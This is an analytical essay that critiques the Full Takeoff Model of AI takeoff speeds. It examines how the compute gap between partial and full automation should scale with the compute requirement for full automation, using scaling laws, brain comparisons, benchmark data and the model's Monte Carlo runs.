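Each source of uncertainty contributes to the slope in proportion to its variance. Suppose constant factors and exponents each add uncertainty about the full requirement with a standard deviation of 2 OOMs, the hard-task factor adds 1 OOM, and all three are independent. When the requirement falls by one OOM, the gap narrows by 0 if the cause is a constant, by about 0.2 if it is an exponent and by 1 if it is the hard-task factor. The slope is then approximately

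(4 × 0 + 4 × 0.2 + 1 × 1) / (4 + 4 + 1) = 0.2

If the exponents had been constants, the slope would have been 1/9, or 0.11. Uncertainty about the exponents therefore makes a constant gap harder to defend. But if the crossing points are like those of the LSTM and the transformer, this uncertainty can't produce Davidson's slope of 0.4 to 0.5 unless the hard-task factor also contributes.

A later crossing point would change that. If a new algorithm overtook the old one only at 1e26 FLOP, the gap would be 4 of the remaining 10 OOMs, and the slope would be 0.4. Such an algorithm would look useless in small experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found a mild version of this, in which some advances that help large language models did nothing for a small one or made it slightly worse, while others helped at every size. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that hurt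 performance at small scales and help only in large runs. An algorithm of this kind that overtakes existing methods at 1e26 FLOP remains hypothetical.

### If full automation is close, each OOM must buy more

A more intuitive argument, which doesn't rely on scaling laws, also implies a fixed share. The AI of 2022 could do less than 1% of cognitive work. If full automation was 11.5 OOMs away, AI had to gain an average of almost 9 percentage points per OOM. If it was only 5.5 OOMs away, AI had to gain about 18 per OOM. If AI gains more per OOM, automating the last 80% of tasks should also take fewer OOMs.

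The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, which present the same framework, list being close to AGI as an argument for a gap of 1 to 2 OOMs and being far from it as an argument for a gap of 4 to 8. Davidson's estimates of the gap at different requirements closely follow this pattern. The table compares each estimate with how far the requirement is from the 3e24 FLOP run of 2022, using the midpoint where he gives a range.

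| Full requirement | Distance from 3e24 (OOMs) | Davidson's gap (OOMs) | Gap as a share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e30 | 5.5 | 2–3 | 45% |
| 1e33 | 8.5 | 3 | 35% |
| 1e36 | 11.5 | 4 | 35% |
| 1e38 | 13.5 | 5–6 | 41% |
| 1e39 | 14.5 | 6 | 41% |

The distance almost triples from the first row to the last, while the share stays between 35% and 45%. Davidson's estimates therefore amount to one curve of progress, stretched or compressed to fit the distance. He may not have reached them by reasoning from steepness, since he weighed several considerations and rounded the results.

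The curve is far from straight in Davidson's central case, where AI gains under 3 percentage points of tasks per OOM before the 20% mark and 20 per OOM after it. If AI gained the same share with every OOM, the last 80% of tasks would take about 80% of the distance, or 9 OOMs for a requirement of 1e36. The argument can still hold with an uneven curve, as long as the curve keeps its shape when the distance changes.

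Unlike the argument from the limits of current AI, this argument also applies to requirements above 1e36. A requirement of 1e39 means progress per OOM is slower than we thought, and a share of 35% then gives a gap of 5.1 OOMs. The increase from 4 to 5.1 is about half of the increase from 4 to 6 in Davidson's estimates. Below 1e36, the steepness argument and the upper bound are both based on the failures of the same AI systems, so they aren't independent reasons for a small gap.

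### Why the curve might not keep its shape

Full automation can be close for two reasons. Either AI improves quickly with compute, or it has less far to go. In symbols,

distance to full automation = capability still missing / capability gained per OOM

The steepness argument assumes that if full automation needs less compute than expected, the reason is that capability rises faster with compute. That would reduce the compute needed for every stage of automation, including the gap between 20% and full automation. But full automation might instead need less compute because AI has less capability left to gain. In that case, the 20% mark might simply be nearer, and the gap could stay at 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

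The less we know about the rate, the more reasonable it is to infer it from a low requirement. If we could measure the rate directly, the requirement would add little. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* roughly estimates that each OOM of effective compute raises an AI's ability in a field by about one standard deviation of human ability. The estimate is based partly on how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did on exams with known human score distributions. At one standard deviation per OOM, a gap of 4 OOMs equals the difference in ability between an average person and the best of about 30,000 people.

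Redwood Research calls its method messy, and exams are a narrow sample of work. But a forecaster who trusted the estimate would have less reason to shrink the gap after learning that full automation needs only 1e30 FLOP. They would mainly conclude that full automation takes less ability than expected, and would still have to consider whether the first 20% also takes less.

A few very hard tasks can also widen the gap between partial and full automation. Suppose AI can do 20% of tasks at 1e30 FLOP and 99% at 1e32, which is a steep rise. If the last 1% needs 1e32.5 FLOP, the gap between 20% and full automation is 2.5 OOMs, or 31% of the OOMs between the 2022 run and full automation. If the last 1% needs 1e36, the gap is 6 OOMs, or 52%. The curves are identical up to 99%, but a forecaster who learned only that full automation needs 1e36 FLOP would wrongly conclude that AI improves little with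 each OOM.

In this example, the gap still widens by one OOM for each OOM increase in the full requirement. But we can't infer the pace of automation in the middle from the total distance to full automation. A forecaster who expects a long tail of very hard tasks can agree with Davidson that a low requirement means a small gap, but has no reason to assume the gap stays at 35% to 45% of that distance.

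## Evidence on how far apart easy and hard tasks lie

A forecaster can also estimate the compute gap by comparing how much compute easy and hard tasks need, without first deciding how much full automation needs. Davidson's estimates of this kind draw on animal brains, human intelligence and the progress of particular AI systems, and they range from half an order of magnitude to about 8. Most of these calculations give the same answer whether full automation needs 1e30 FLOP or 1e36, usually because they don't use that requirement as an input. In those cases, the unchanged answer isn't evidence that the gap is constant.

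### Chimpanzees and rats

Human brains perform about three times as much computation as chimpanzee brains. In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson guesses that better "software" gives humans another factor of three, for a total of about ten. How much more training compute this implies depends on how brains are compared to models. If a model ten times larger also needs ten times as much data, it takes 100 times as much compute to train. If training compute is proportional to the computation a brain performs while growing up, the ratio is about ten, because chimpanzees and humans learn for similar lengths of time. So if chimpanzee-level AI could do a fifth of cognitive tasks and human-level AI could do all of them, the gap would be 1 to 2 orders of magnitude.

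Using rats as the comparison gives a much wider gap. Their brains are 2 OOMs smaller than ours, or 3 with an allowance for software, and Davidson thinks it "not crazy" that rats selected for the purpose could do 20% of cognitive tasks. The same two analogies then give gaps of about 6 and 4.5 OOMs. He finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible and settles on a gap of roughly 3 OOMs. The estimate depends mostly on which animal is assumed to be capable of 20% of tasks, and there is very little evidence for choosing one.

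Davidson's reviewer offers some support for the assumption that larger brains need more experience. According to *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, cats have 250 million cortical neurons and understand at two weeks that a hidden object still exists, while humans have 16.3 billion and take eight months. Humans thus have 65 times as many neurons but take only 17 times as long, so the time grows with about the 0.7 power of the neuron count, although the reviewer calls the relationship roughly linear. At that rate, a brain ten times larger would need five times as much experience, which puts the chimpanzee gap at 1.7 OOMs.

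If artificial networks need less compute than expected to match a brain, the requirements for partial and full automation fall by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. The ratio would shrink if the full requirement were low because data needs grow slowly with model size. Suppose full automation needs a model with 1e14 parameters, and above 1e10 parameters compute grows in proportion to model size instead of with its square. The full requirement then falls by 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) and the chimpanzee gap falls from 2 OOMs to 1, so the gap shrinks by 0.25 OOMs for each OOM drop in the full requirement.

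### Brain size and IQ

Davidson makes a similar argument from differences between people. He estimates from studies of brain volume that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. Making a brain ten times larger takes about 24 successive 10% increases, which would add about 110 points. He thinks that raising IQ from 45 to 155 would be enough to go from performing less than 20% of tasks to nearly all of them. If training compute grows as the square of model size, a tenfold increase in size corresponds to a compute gap of 2 OOMs.

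He also shows that other assumptions make the gap smaller. People with larger brains don't get more years of experience, so training compute might grow only in proportion to brain size, which would halve the gap to one order of magnitude. Using a narrower range of IQs, from 70 to 125, would halve it again.

*Scaling laws vs individual differences* notes that natural human brain volume varies by less than a factor of two. Davidson's figure is about 33 points per doubling, so most of the 110 points are extrapolated beyond what researchers have observed in people. People with similar brain sizes also differ widely in ability, which suggests that much of the variation has other causes.

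The estimated gap also depends on whether the rate of improvement comes from data on brains or on AI systems. At 15 IQ points per standard deviation, 110 points is 7.3 standard deviations. Redwood Research estimates that the correlation between brain size and IQ implies 2 to 6 standard deviations per OOM of training compute, which would put the gap between 1.2 and 3.7 OOMs. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* gives a rate in this range, 90 IQ points for close to 2 OOMs. But Redwood Research estimates only about 1 standard deviation per OOM from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and finds similar steps between OpenAI's later reasoning models on programming and maths contests. At that rate, 110 points would take more than 7 OOMs.

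### The first and last benchmarks that language models solve

Evidence from AI systems does not depend on the analogy with brains. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the test scores of GPT-3 and seven smaller models. He grouped the tests into 11 categories, including translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic, and rescaled the scores from 0% for guessing to 100% for the best possible result. He then fitted the scores against each model's loss and used scaling laws to convert loss into compute.

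In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates the gap from Finnveden's graphs. If scores rise in straight lines, the first test category passes 90% with about 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) less compute than the last. If they follow S-shaped curves, the gap is about 5 OOMs. Davidson lowers this to 4 by leaving out text completion, which closely resembles what the models did in training. He then lowers it to 3 to reflect the Chinchilla study's better balance of model size and data, and adds 2 because economic tasks vary more than language tests. This gives his best guess of 5 OOMs, of which 3 come from adjusted data and 2 from judgement.

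The tests probably understate the spread in difficulty. Many of their designers kept only questions that an existing language model got wrong, which matched the tests' difficulty to the models of the time. Finnveden thought this partly explained why most categories improved at similar rates. The extrapolations also leave out ANLI, the test with the worst scores, whose questions people wrote to fool language models.

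Errors in the extrapolation have the opposite effect. They exaggerate the distance between the earliest and latest forecasts, because the earliest is likely to be too early and the latest too late. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* found that compute predicts average scores moderately well but performance on individual tasks less well, and the estimated distance depends on the individual forecasts at the two extremes.

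Davidson's Chinchilla adjustment is a case where a direct estimate does move with the full requirement, since the newer scaling laws lower both.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and Go

Another approach is to estimate the compute needed to go from poor to excellent performance in one field. GPT-3 used about 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute than GPT-2. Davidson's rough sense is that two more improvements of that size would take AI from 20% of language tasks to all of them. That makes 5 OOMs, which he reduces to 4 to allow for better scaling laws. He admits that people may be worse at noticing differences between systems much less intelligent than they are.

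This estimate of the gap should shrink if full automation needs little compute. If it needs 1e30, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude would mean that 1e26 is enough for 20% automation, but Davidson doesn't think even 1e27 would be enough. Learning that full automation needs only 1e30 would therefore be evidence that later improvements matter more than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggested.

Go provides a more objective scale. Players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. About 2,800 points separate an intermediate amateur from the world's best player, and each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to DeepMind's Go systems. Crossing that range took 4 to 9 doublings, or roughly 1 to 3 OOMs of training compute. But intermediate amateurs can't make a living from Go. Starting a little below professional level halves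 the distance to 1,400 points, which takes about 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs.

The Go estimate depends on how one kind of system improves at one game, so it would hardly change if full automation needed less compute. For the same reason, it is weak evidence about the gap for the whole economy.

### The reviewer's objection

Progress within one field doesn't measure the gap between tasks that are easy for AI and tasks that are hard for it. AI has already crossed the whole human range in some fields and barely entered it in others. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer rates this problem as severe and argues that evidence from one field can overstate the gap by including skill levels nobody would pay for, as in Go, and understate it by ignoring how much difficulty varies between fields.

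The reviewer accepts IQ as evidence, but only for a lower bound on the gap. The IQ calculation accounts only for differences in the IQ a person needs for each task. Tasks also differ in how hard they are for machines relative to humans, and automating the ones that are relatively harder for machines should take more compute. The chimpanzee comparison has a similar weakness. Larger primate brains might overtake us at everything at roughly the same time because they are built like ours, whereas AI is built differently and can become useful in many fields long before it surpasses people in all of them.

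In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson acknowledges that the evidence from brains and from single fields underestimates the gap, and points out that a person with an IQ of 45 can't multiply seven-digit numbers but a calculator can. He gives differences between fields a weight of 4 out of 5, and the other direct estimates only 2 or 3. But he combines them all into a best guess of about 4 orders of magnitude, which is below his best guess of 5 from differences between fields.

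As the reviewer says, if several lower bounds are accurate, only the highest matters. If the gap is above 1 OOM and also above 4 OOMs, then it is above 4, and averaging the bounds to 2.5 makes no sense. But these bounds are rough guesses, and the highest of several rough guesses is likely to be too high. If five methods all estimated the same true bound with independent errors of 1 OOM, the highest estimate would be about 1.2 OOMs too high on average. A sensible estimate is therefore above Davidson's average but below the highest figure on his list.

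The reviewer also defines the gap more broadly than Davidson does, as the distance from the easiest task to the hardest. If difficulty were spread evenly over 10 OOMs, the reviewer's gap would be 10 OOMs and Davidson's would be 8, because his gap starts once AI can do 20% of tasks. A calculator's advantage at arithmetic widens Davidson's gap only if such tasks make up enough of the economy to lower the compute needed to reach 20%.

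### How uneven AI's abilities are now

More recent data compare fields directly, though in units of time rather than compute. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied its time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks and to Tesla's self-driving data. In software, maths contests and science questions, the best models had time horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes. In tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. These shorter horizons were growing about as fast and were only about two years behind. Since effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, two years is roughly 2 OOMs of effective compute.

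Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied a much broader range of jobs in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They had 41 language models attempt examples of more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of occupations, and people with experience of each job rated the results. The models' work was usable without edits 60% of the time. Across job families, the rate ranged from 49.8% in law to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only the text-based part of the work.

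The models' success rates rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year, so the difference between law and repair equals about two years of progress. Task length affected success less than in METR's software tests. The task length at which models reached a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, so they reached that rate on 24-hour tasks about 22 months after they reached it on 5-minute tasks. The table converts these lags into compute, assuming that effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year.

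| Comparison | Difference in performance | Lag in years | Approximate gap (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and computer use, METR | Horizons 40 to 100 times shorter | 2 | 2 |
| Repair and legal work, Mertens and colleagues | 69.0% and 49.8% success | 1.9–2.4 | 2 |
| 5-minute and 24-hour tasks, Mertens and colleagues | Task length differs by a factor of 288 | 1.8 | 2 |

The agreement is partly luck, and all three figures probably understate the full gap. Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks on which GPT-4 predicted that language models would save at least 10% of the time, which removes much of the hardest work. Comparing averages for whole job families also hides differences between tasks in the same job. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, depend on skills that its benchmarks mostly don't test. Progress can also be much slower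 in some domains. The horizon for self-driving, for example, doubled only about every 20 months. That lag can't be converted into OOMs, though, because self-driving software doesn't improve in step with the largest training runs.

Converting years into OOMs also assumes that progress over time has the same effect as more compute. Mertens and colleagues found that newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, but among models of similar age, the larger ones were better mainly on short tasks. Davidson defines the gap at fixed algorithms, so if scale alone improves performance on long tasks only a little, his gap is wider than these lags imply.

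The spread across the whole economy is probably larger still. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects time horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. According to *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, AI could find information in texts that would take most people days to read, but it completed only a little over 40% of simple computer tasks that take people about two minutes. Tasks that are harder for AI may not pay more. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant correlation between the success rate of OpenAI's o1 and the price of the job. This matters for the 20% mark because Davidson weights tasks by what people earn doing them.

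This evidence doesn't show how a forecaster should change the gap if full automation needs less compute. The lags were measured between kinds of work that AI can already partly do, but the compute needed for full automation depends on work that AI can't do yet. If full automation needs little compute, that remaining work is closer than expected, but the distance between web browsing and programming might not change.

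### Why partial automation may be impractical

AI can often do a task before it becomes useful for that task, but the direct estimates so far assume that both happen at the same time. An AI that can write a presentation from a plan in a specific format saves little time if someone first has to put the plan in that format. Davidson cites a 2018 study by Brynjolfsson, which found that most occupations include some tasks that machine learning could automate, but that employers usually have to redesign the job to benefit.

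*Takeoff speeds report* uses a toy model to show how strong this effect could be. In the model, all work consists of 100 low-level tasks, and each job uses 90 of them. AI learns the 100 tasks one at a time in random order, but employers can't use it in a job until it can do 80 of that job's 90 tasks.

On average, AI can do 80 of a job's 90 tasks once it has learned about 89 of the 100 tasks. Because jobs share most of their tasks, AI reaches this point in all of them at nearly the same time. After learning 86 tasks, it is useful in very few jobs. After 88, with 12 left before full automation, it is useful in about a third of jobs and does more than 20% of all work. If employers could use each ability immediately, AI would do 20% of all work after learning 20 tasks, with 80 left.

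Suppose each new task takes 0.05 OOMs more compute than the one before, so the last 80 tasks span 4 OOMs. The practical barrier then cuts the gap from 4 OOMs to 0.6. If AI were useful after only 45 of a job's 90 tasks, the gap would be about 2.5 OOMs. The result also depends on the tasks being evenly spaced. If the last task alone needs 3 OOMs more than the one before it, the gap is at least 3 OOMs, however late employers start using AI.

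The barrier narrows the gap at any full requirement, because it raises the compute needed for partial automation but not for full automation. It can also make the gap depend less on the full requirement. If a higher full requirement stretches the spacing between all the tasks by the same factor, the gap with the barrier is always about 15% of the gap without it. A gap that would otherwise widen by 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) for each OOM added to the full requirement then widens by 0.06. But if the full requirement is higher only because the last task is harder, the gap still widens by one OOM for each OOM added.

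Davidson gives practical barriers a weight of 4 out of 5, partly because "readily perform" allows only a year for reorganising work. But he notes that AI may let employers restructure a job so that it no longer needs the tasks AI can't do, which would weaken these barriers. The reviewer would prefer to model delays in adoption separately. A delay and a narrow gap both shorten the time between partial and full automation, but they can lead to quite different patterns of growth along the way.

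### What direct estimates imply about the slope

As with the estimate behind *GATE*, evidence that the gap is 4 OOMs fits a constant gap, a constant partial requirement and a fixed share equally well. To estimate the slope directly, researchers would need to measure the gap for several approaches to AI that need different amounts of compute for full automation. The closest evidence so far is the comparison of older and newer scaling laws, which suggests that the gap and the requirement fall together.

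Direct evidence can still limit the slope. The slope equals the correlation between the gap and the full requirement, multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations:

slope = correlation × (standard deviation of gap / standard deviation of full requirement)

Because a correlation can't exceed 1, the slope can't exceed the ratio of the gap's standard deviation to the full requirement's. If the full requirement has a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) and direct evidence narrowed the gap's to 0.5, the slope could be at most 0.17, and a constant gap would be a good approximation. But Davidson's range of 1 to 8 OOMs for the gap corresponds to a standard deviation of 2 or more, which allows slopes up to at least 0.67. With a standard deviation of 2, his slope of 0.4 to 0.5 requires a correlation of 0.6 to 0.75. The direct estimates are equally compatible with that correlation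 and with none.

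## How forecasting models set the gap and what it changes

Whoever builds a forecasting model has to decide whether lowering the full requirement changes the gap, and by how much. In a single run of the Full Takeoff Model (FTM), the user enters both quantities, so the gap stays at 4 OOMs until the user changes it too. In the thousands of random runs behind Davidson's main results, the two quantities are correlated.

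### From two inputs to a whole curve

The post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains that the FTM interpolates the curve between the 20% and 100% marks. The model's code divides the gap into seven equal steps, with the 50% mark four steps below the full requirement and the 20% mark seven steps below it. The code also sets marks below the gap, with 10% at 8.5 steps below the full requirement, 5% at 9.5 and the very first tasks at 10.5. Between these marks, the share of tasks rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

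With a full requirement of 1e36 FLOP and a gap of 4 OOMs, AI can do its first tasks at 1e30 FLOP, a fifth of all tasks at 1e32 and half of them at about 5e33. The distance from the first tasks to the 20% mark is always half the gap, so narrowing the gap without changing the full requirement delays both the start of automation and the 20% mark.

Some combinations of inputs contradict what AI could do when Davidson wrote his report. One early user of the model thought full automation needed only 3e29 FLOP. With a gap of 4 OOMs, the first tasks would need 3e23 FLOP, and the 3e24 FLOP training run of 2022 would have been enough for about 9% of all cognitive tasks. Citing Davidson's assumption, this user suggested cutting the gap to 2 OOMs, which raises the requirement for the first tasks to 3e26 FLOP, above the 2022 run. Going from Davidson's central settings to these changes the gap by 2 OOMs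 and the full-automation requirement by 6.5 OOMs, a slope of about 0.3 OOMs of gap per OOM of requirement.

The same user also doubled the returns to software research, so that each doubling of cumulative spending produces 2.5 doublings of algorithmic efficiency instead of 1.25. In the model with all three changes, AI automates 4% of AI research and development (R&D) in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and progress is runaway by mid-2028. Changing the gap is nearly necessary at this compute requirement for full automation, though the user called it optional.

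### The correlation in the random runs

For his main results, Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs and reported the spread of outcomes, a method called Monte Carlo analysis. According to footnotes in the version that Open Philanthropy published, each input has a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value. Half the draws fall between the first two and half between the last two, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The compute requirement for full automation is instead drawn from the Bio Anchors distribution.

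The correlation between the full requirement and the gap is described as "medium" in the summary, and the figure is in a separate matrix. Even an exact figure wouldn't be enough to calculate the slope, which also depends on how widely each quantity varies. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the gap has a standard deviation of 2 OOMs. The slope is then a third if the requirement has a standard deviation of 3 OOMs, but only 0.2 if that standard deviation is 5 OOMs. Both slopes are lower than the 0.4 to 0.5 in Davidson's own estimates, although the rejection rule makes the slope steeper at low requirements.

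If Davidson overestimated the correlations, as he suspects, the extreme outcomes are too extreme. He also links a low requirement for full automation to fast growth in AI investment, because investment then starts from a lower base. A draw with a low requirement is therefore likely to have a narrow gap and fast-growing budgets, both of which shorten takeoff. Draws with a high requirement tend to have the opposite. Open Philanthropy notes in its footnotes that no input can fall outside the range set by its conservative and aggressive values, which partly offsets this effect by limiting the extreme outcomes.

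### Two sets of runs

Davidson repeated the analysis for readers who think his compute requirements are too high. This second set of results uses a distribution with a median of about 1e31 FLOP instead of 1e36. The table gives takeoff times in years, for tasks in the general economy unless marked otherwise.

| | Median requirement 1e36 | Median requirement 1e31 |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff, 10th percentile | 0.8 | 0.5 |
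| Takeoff, median | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Takeoff, 90th percentile | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| Takeoff for hardware and software R&D tasks, median | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Median year of full automation | 2043 | 2034 |

Lowering the typical compute requirement for full automation by 5 OOMs cuts the median takeoff by 1.2 years, or about 40%. The slow tail shrinks more, from 12.5 years to 6.1, but the median for R&D tasks falls by only 14%. The model's results also shift a little between versions. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median arrival date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years, which is 0.7 years longer than in the runs with the higher requirement. That difference is unexplained, and it is more than half as large as the 1.2-year effect of lowering the requirement.

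The correlation probably contributes very little to the difference between the two analyses. Epoch AI says the second analysis differs from the first only in the distribution of the requirement. If so, both draw the gap from the same distribution, with a median of 4 OOMs before any rejections. A correlation only determines which gaps go with which requirements within one set of runs, so it doesn't shift the whole distribution of gaps when all the requirements fall.

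The same requirement therefore comes with different gaps in the two sets. In the first, 1e31 is an unusually low draw, so the correlation tends to pair it with a narrow gap. In the second, 1e31 is the middle of the distribution and the typical gap is 4 OOMs. A forecaster who believes that a requirement of 1e31 implies a narrower gap, regardless of what others expected, should have lowered the distribution of gaps too.

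Instead, the rejection rule creates most of the link between the gap and the full requirement. On the model's curve, the 1% mark lies 1.47 times the gap below the full requirement, and the rule discards draws that put this mark below the 3e24 FLOP run of 2022. That allows gaps of up to 7.8 OOMs at a requirement of 1e36, but only 4.4 at 1e31. If the conservative and aggressive values for the gap are 8 and 1 OOMs, the ends of Davidson's plausible range, the median gap among the surviving draws is about 3.9 OOMs at 1e36 and 2.7 at 1e31. The 2.7 figure is close to what Davidson would have estimated directly, so the missing adjustment may not have distorted the results much.

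### Lowering the requirement and leaving the gap alone

Takeoff is faster in the second set of runs both because the gap is narrower and because developers cross each OOM of it more quickly. A run with a requirement of 1e31 and a gap fixed at 4 OOMs would separate the two effects. Davidson's simple calculation, which leaves out AI automation, gives a rough idea of the result.

In that calculation, effective compute grows by 0.7 OOMs a year until the largest run's share of the world's AI chips reaches its ceiling, and by 0.4 afterwards. Davidson estimated in 2023 that there was room to raise the share by 3 to 4 OOMs, but that only 1 to 2 would remain by 2030, so reaching the 20% mark early leaves more room. These speeds imply the following crossing times:

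| Gap | 1 OOM of room left | 2 or more OOMs of room left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 OOMs | 7.5 years | 5.7 years |
| 3 OOMs | 5.0 years | 4.3 years |
| 2 OOMs | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |

The top-right cell combines a low requirement with an unchanged gap. Takeoff there is 1.8 years shorter than in the top-left cell, only because developers cross the gap faster. Narrowing the gap to 2 OOMs then shortens takeoff by another 2.8 years. If the gap narrows first, that change alone shortens takeoff by the full 4.6 years, because developers cross 2 OOMs before they run out of room to scale up, whether the requirement is high or low. The narrower gap therefore accounts for 60% to 100% of the reduction, depending on which change is counted first.

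The gap matters to a similar degree in the FTM itself. Davidson says the random runs are faster than his central scenario partly because their median gap is 3.3 OOMs rather than 4, which shortens takeoff from about 5 years to about 4. Another year comes from the possibility that R&D is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. At that rate, narrowing the gap from 3.9 to 2.7 OOMs would shorten takeoff by about 1.7 years, which is more than the difference between the two sets of runs. This estimate is too crude to show how much of the difference comes from crossing the gap faster, but it suggests that a constant gap would remove much of the effect.

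However, the rejection rule excludes a constant gap of 4 OOMs if full automation needs less than about 2e30. Testing that gap at 1e30 would require assuming that the AI of 2022 could already do more than 1% of cognitive work.

Davidson also ranked the inputs by how much takeoff changes when each moves from its conservative to its aggressive value while the others stay fixed. The compute required for full automation ranked first and the gap second. Because the gap stayed fixed while the requirement varied, the requirement's top rank doesn't depend on any link between the two.

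### Why a wider gap brings full automation forward

A narrow compute gap shortens takeoff. But if the compute needed for full automation is fixed, a narrow gap also delays full automation, because partly capable AI has less time to help with the research.

A toy model in Open Philanthropy's footnotes shows how much this help can speed up progress. The speed of progress is 1 divided by the share of tasks that people still do, so it doubles by the time AI has taken over half of them. Automating the last 80% of tasks then takes 0.32 units of time, 2.5 times faster than the 0.8 units it would take without AI's help. The FTM gives about the same ratio.

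Suppose effective compute grows at 0.4 OOMs a year before the 20% mark and 2.5 times as fast after it, which is 1 OOM a year. Let *D* be the distance in OOMs from today's largest run to the full requirement, and *G* the gap. Then

years to full automation = (*D* − *G*) / 0.4 + *G* / 1

For each order of magnitude that the gap widens, 20% automation arrives 2.5 years sooner, takeoff lasts a year longer, and full automation arrives 1.5 years sooner. Davidson's experiments with the Full Takeoff Model gave the same figures.

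His assumption about the gap therefore pulls dates and takeoff times in opposite directions. If a low requirement comes with a narrow gap, full automation is still early, but not as early as it would be with a constant gap. If a high requirement comes with a wide gap, partly capable AI makes up some of the delay. The dates in Davidson's summary show this:

| Full requirement | Gap (OOMs) | Bio Anchors date | FTM date |
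|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 1e36 | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 1e39 | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

(Davidson lists the shift in the last row as 8 years, but the dates are 12 years apart.)

The dates span 19 years in Bio Anchors and 12 in the FTM. If the gap had been 4 OOMs in every row, the rule of 1.5 years per OOM would put the first date at about 2036 or 2037 and the last at 2053, a span of 16 or 17 years. By this estimate, letting the gap vary with the requirement accounts for more than half of the narrowing, and other features of the FTM account for the rest.

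The correlation also affects the probability of extreme dates. Davidson thinks that avoiding full automation before 2060 probably takes both a large compute requirement and a narrow gap. He assumes the two are positively correlated, which makes this combination rare. A forecaster who sees no link between them should put more weight than he does on very late dates, and also on very early ones, which need a low requirement and a wide gap.

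All of this assumes that the gap widens and nothing else changes. One critic of the model objects that whatever widens the gap may also make AI less useful in research. For example, if it is hard to fit AI into complicated work, human labour remains a bottleneck even after AI takes over many tasks. The critic raised the gap from 4 to 7 OOMs, made human labour a tighter bottleneck in R&D, and removed the option of substituting thinking time for training. Full automation then came later than in the central scenario, even though it required the same amount of compute.

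Under the model's formula for automation, automating half the tasks can raise output by at most a factor of 8 at the default setting and about 3.5 at the critic's setting, however many AIs are running. Davidson claims that a slower takeoff means earlier full automation. This holds if only the gap changes, but whether it holds in general depends on why the gap is wide.

### When harder full automation brings earlier investment

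The critic also found a problem with the part of the curve below 20%. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need much more reinforcement learning but keeps their estimate for the easiest fifth. They raise the full requirement from 1e36 to 1e39 and widen the gap from 4 to 7 OOMs, which keeps the 20% mark at 1e32. The date at which AI can do 6% of tasks should stay roughly the same, but in the FTM it moves forward by about two and a half years.

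The interpolation rule causes this because it builds the whole curve out of sevenths of the gap, so a wider gap stretches the curve below the 20% mark as well as above it. The critic wrote an alternative rule that ties the lower marks to the 20% requirement and gives the same curve as the original rule at Davidson's central settings.

| Share of tasks | 1e36, gap of 4 | 1e39, gap of 7, original rule | 1e39, gap of 7, critic's rule |
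|---|---|---|---|
| First tasks | 1e30.0 | 1e28.5 | 1e30.0 |
| 5% | 1e30.6 | 1e29.5 | 1e30.6 |
| 10% | 1e31.1 | 1e30.5 | 1e31.1 |
| 20% | 1e32.0 | 1e32.0 | 1e32.0 |
| 50% | 1e33.7 | 1e35.0 | 1e36.7 |
| 100% | 1e36.0 | 1e39.0 | 1e39.0 |

The 6% mark triggers what Davidson calls "wake up", when investors and governments recognise AI's potential. After that, the human labour and equipment devoted to hardware research grow by 17% a year instead of 4%, and developers start using a rapidly rising share of the world's chips. Under the original rule, making the last tasks harder lowers the compute needed to trigger wake-up from about 5e30 to 5e29 FLOP, so the investment boom starts earlier.

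The critic's rule doesn't move the boom but puts the 50% mark much higher, so AI helps less in the middle of the gap. Takeoff then lasts 11 years instead of 8.6.

The original rule also gives an odd result in the opposite case, when the gap is close to zero. Suppose a new technique will take AI straight from 20% of tasks to all of them, so the 20% and 100% marks are both at 1e32. That rule then compresses the whole curve, so AI can do nothing below 1e32 and everything above it. Investors recognize AI's potential three years later than in the central scenario, and full automation comes only a little over a year sooner. Under the critic's rule, the compute requirements for early tasks don't change, and full automation comes 3.4 years sooner.

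How steep does the slope have to be for this to happen? The 6% mark lies about 1.33 times the gap below the full requirement. When the full requirement rises by one OOM and the gap widens by the slope, the change in the 6% mark is

1 − 1.33 × slope

At a slope of 0.75, changing the full requirement does not move the 6% mark. At Davidson's slope of 0.5, an extra OOM in the full requirement raises the 6% mark by a third of an OOM, so the model behaves sensibly for someone who shares his view. Above 0.75, a higher full requirement lowers the 6% mark, so investment comes earlier. That affects anyone who thinks the main uncertainty is about the hardest tasks. It also affects the early user with a requirement of 3e29 and a gap of 2 OOMs. If that user moved to a requirement of 1e33 and a gap of 5 OOMs, which implies a slope of 0.85, the 20% mark would rise but the investment boom would come sooner.

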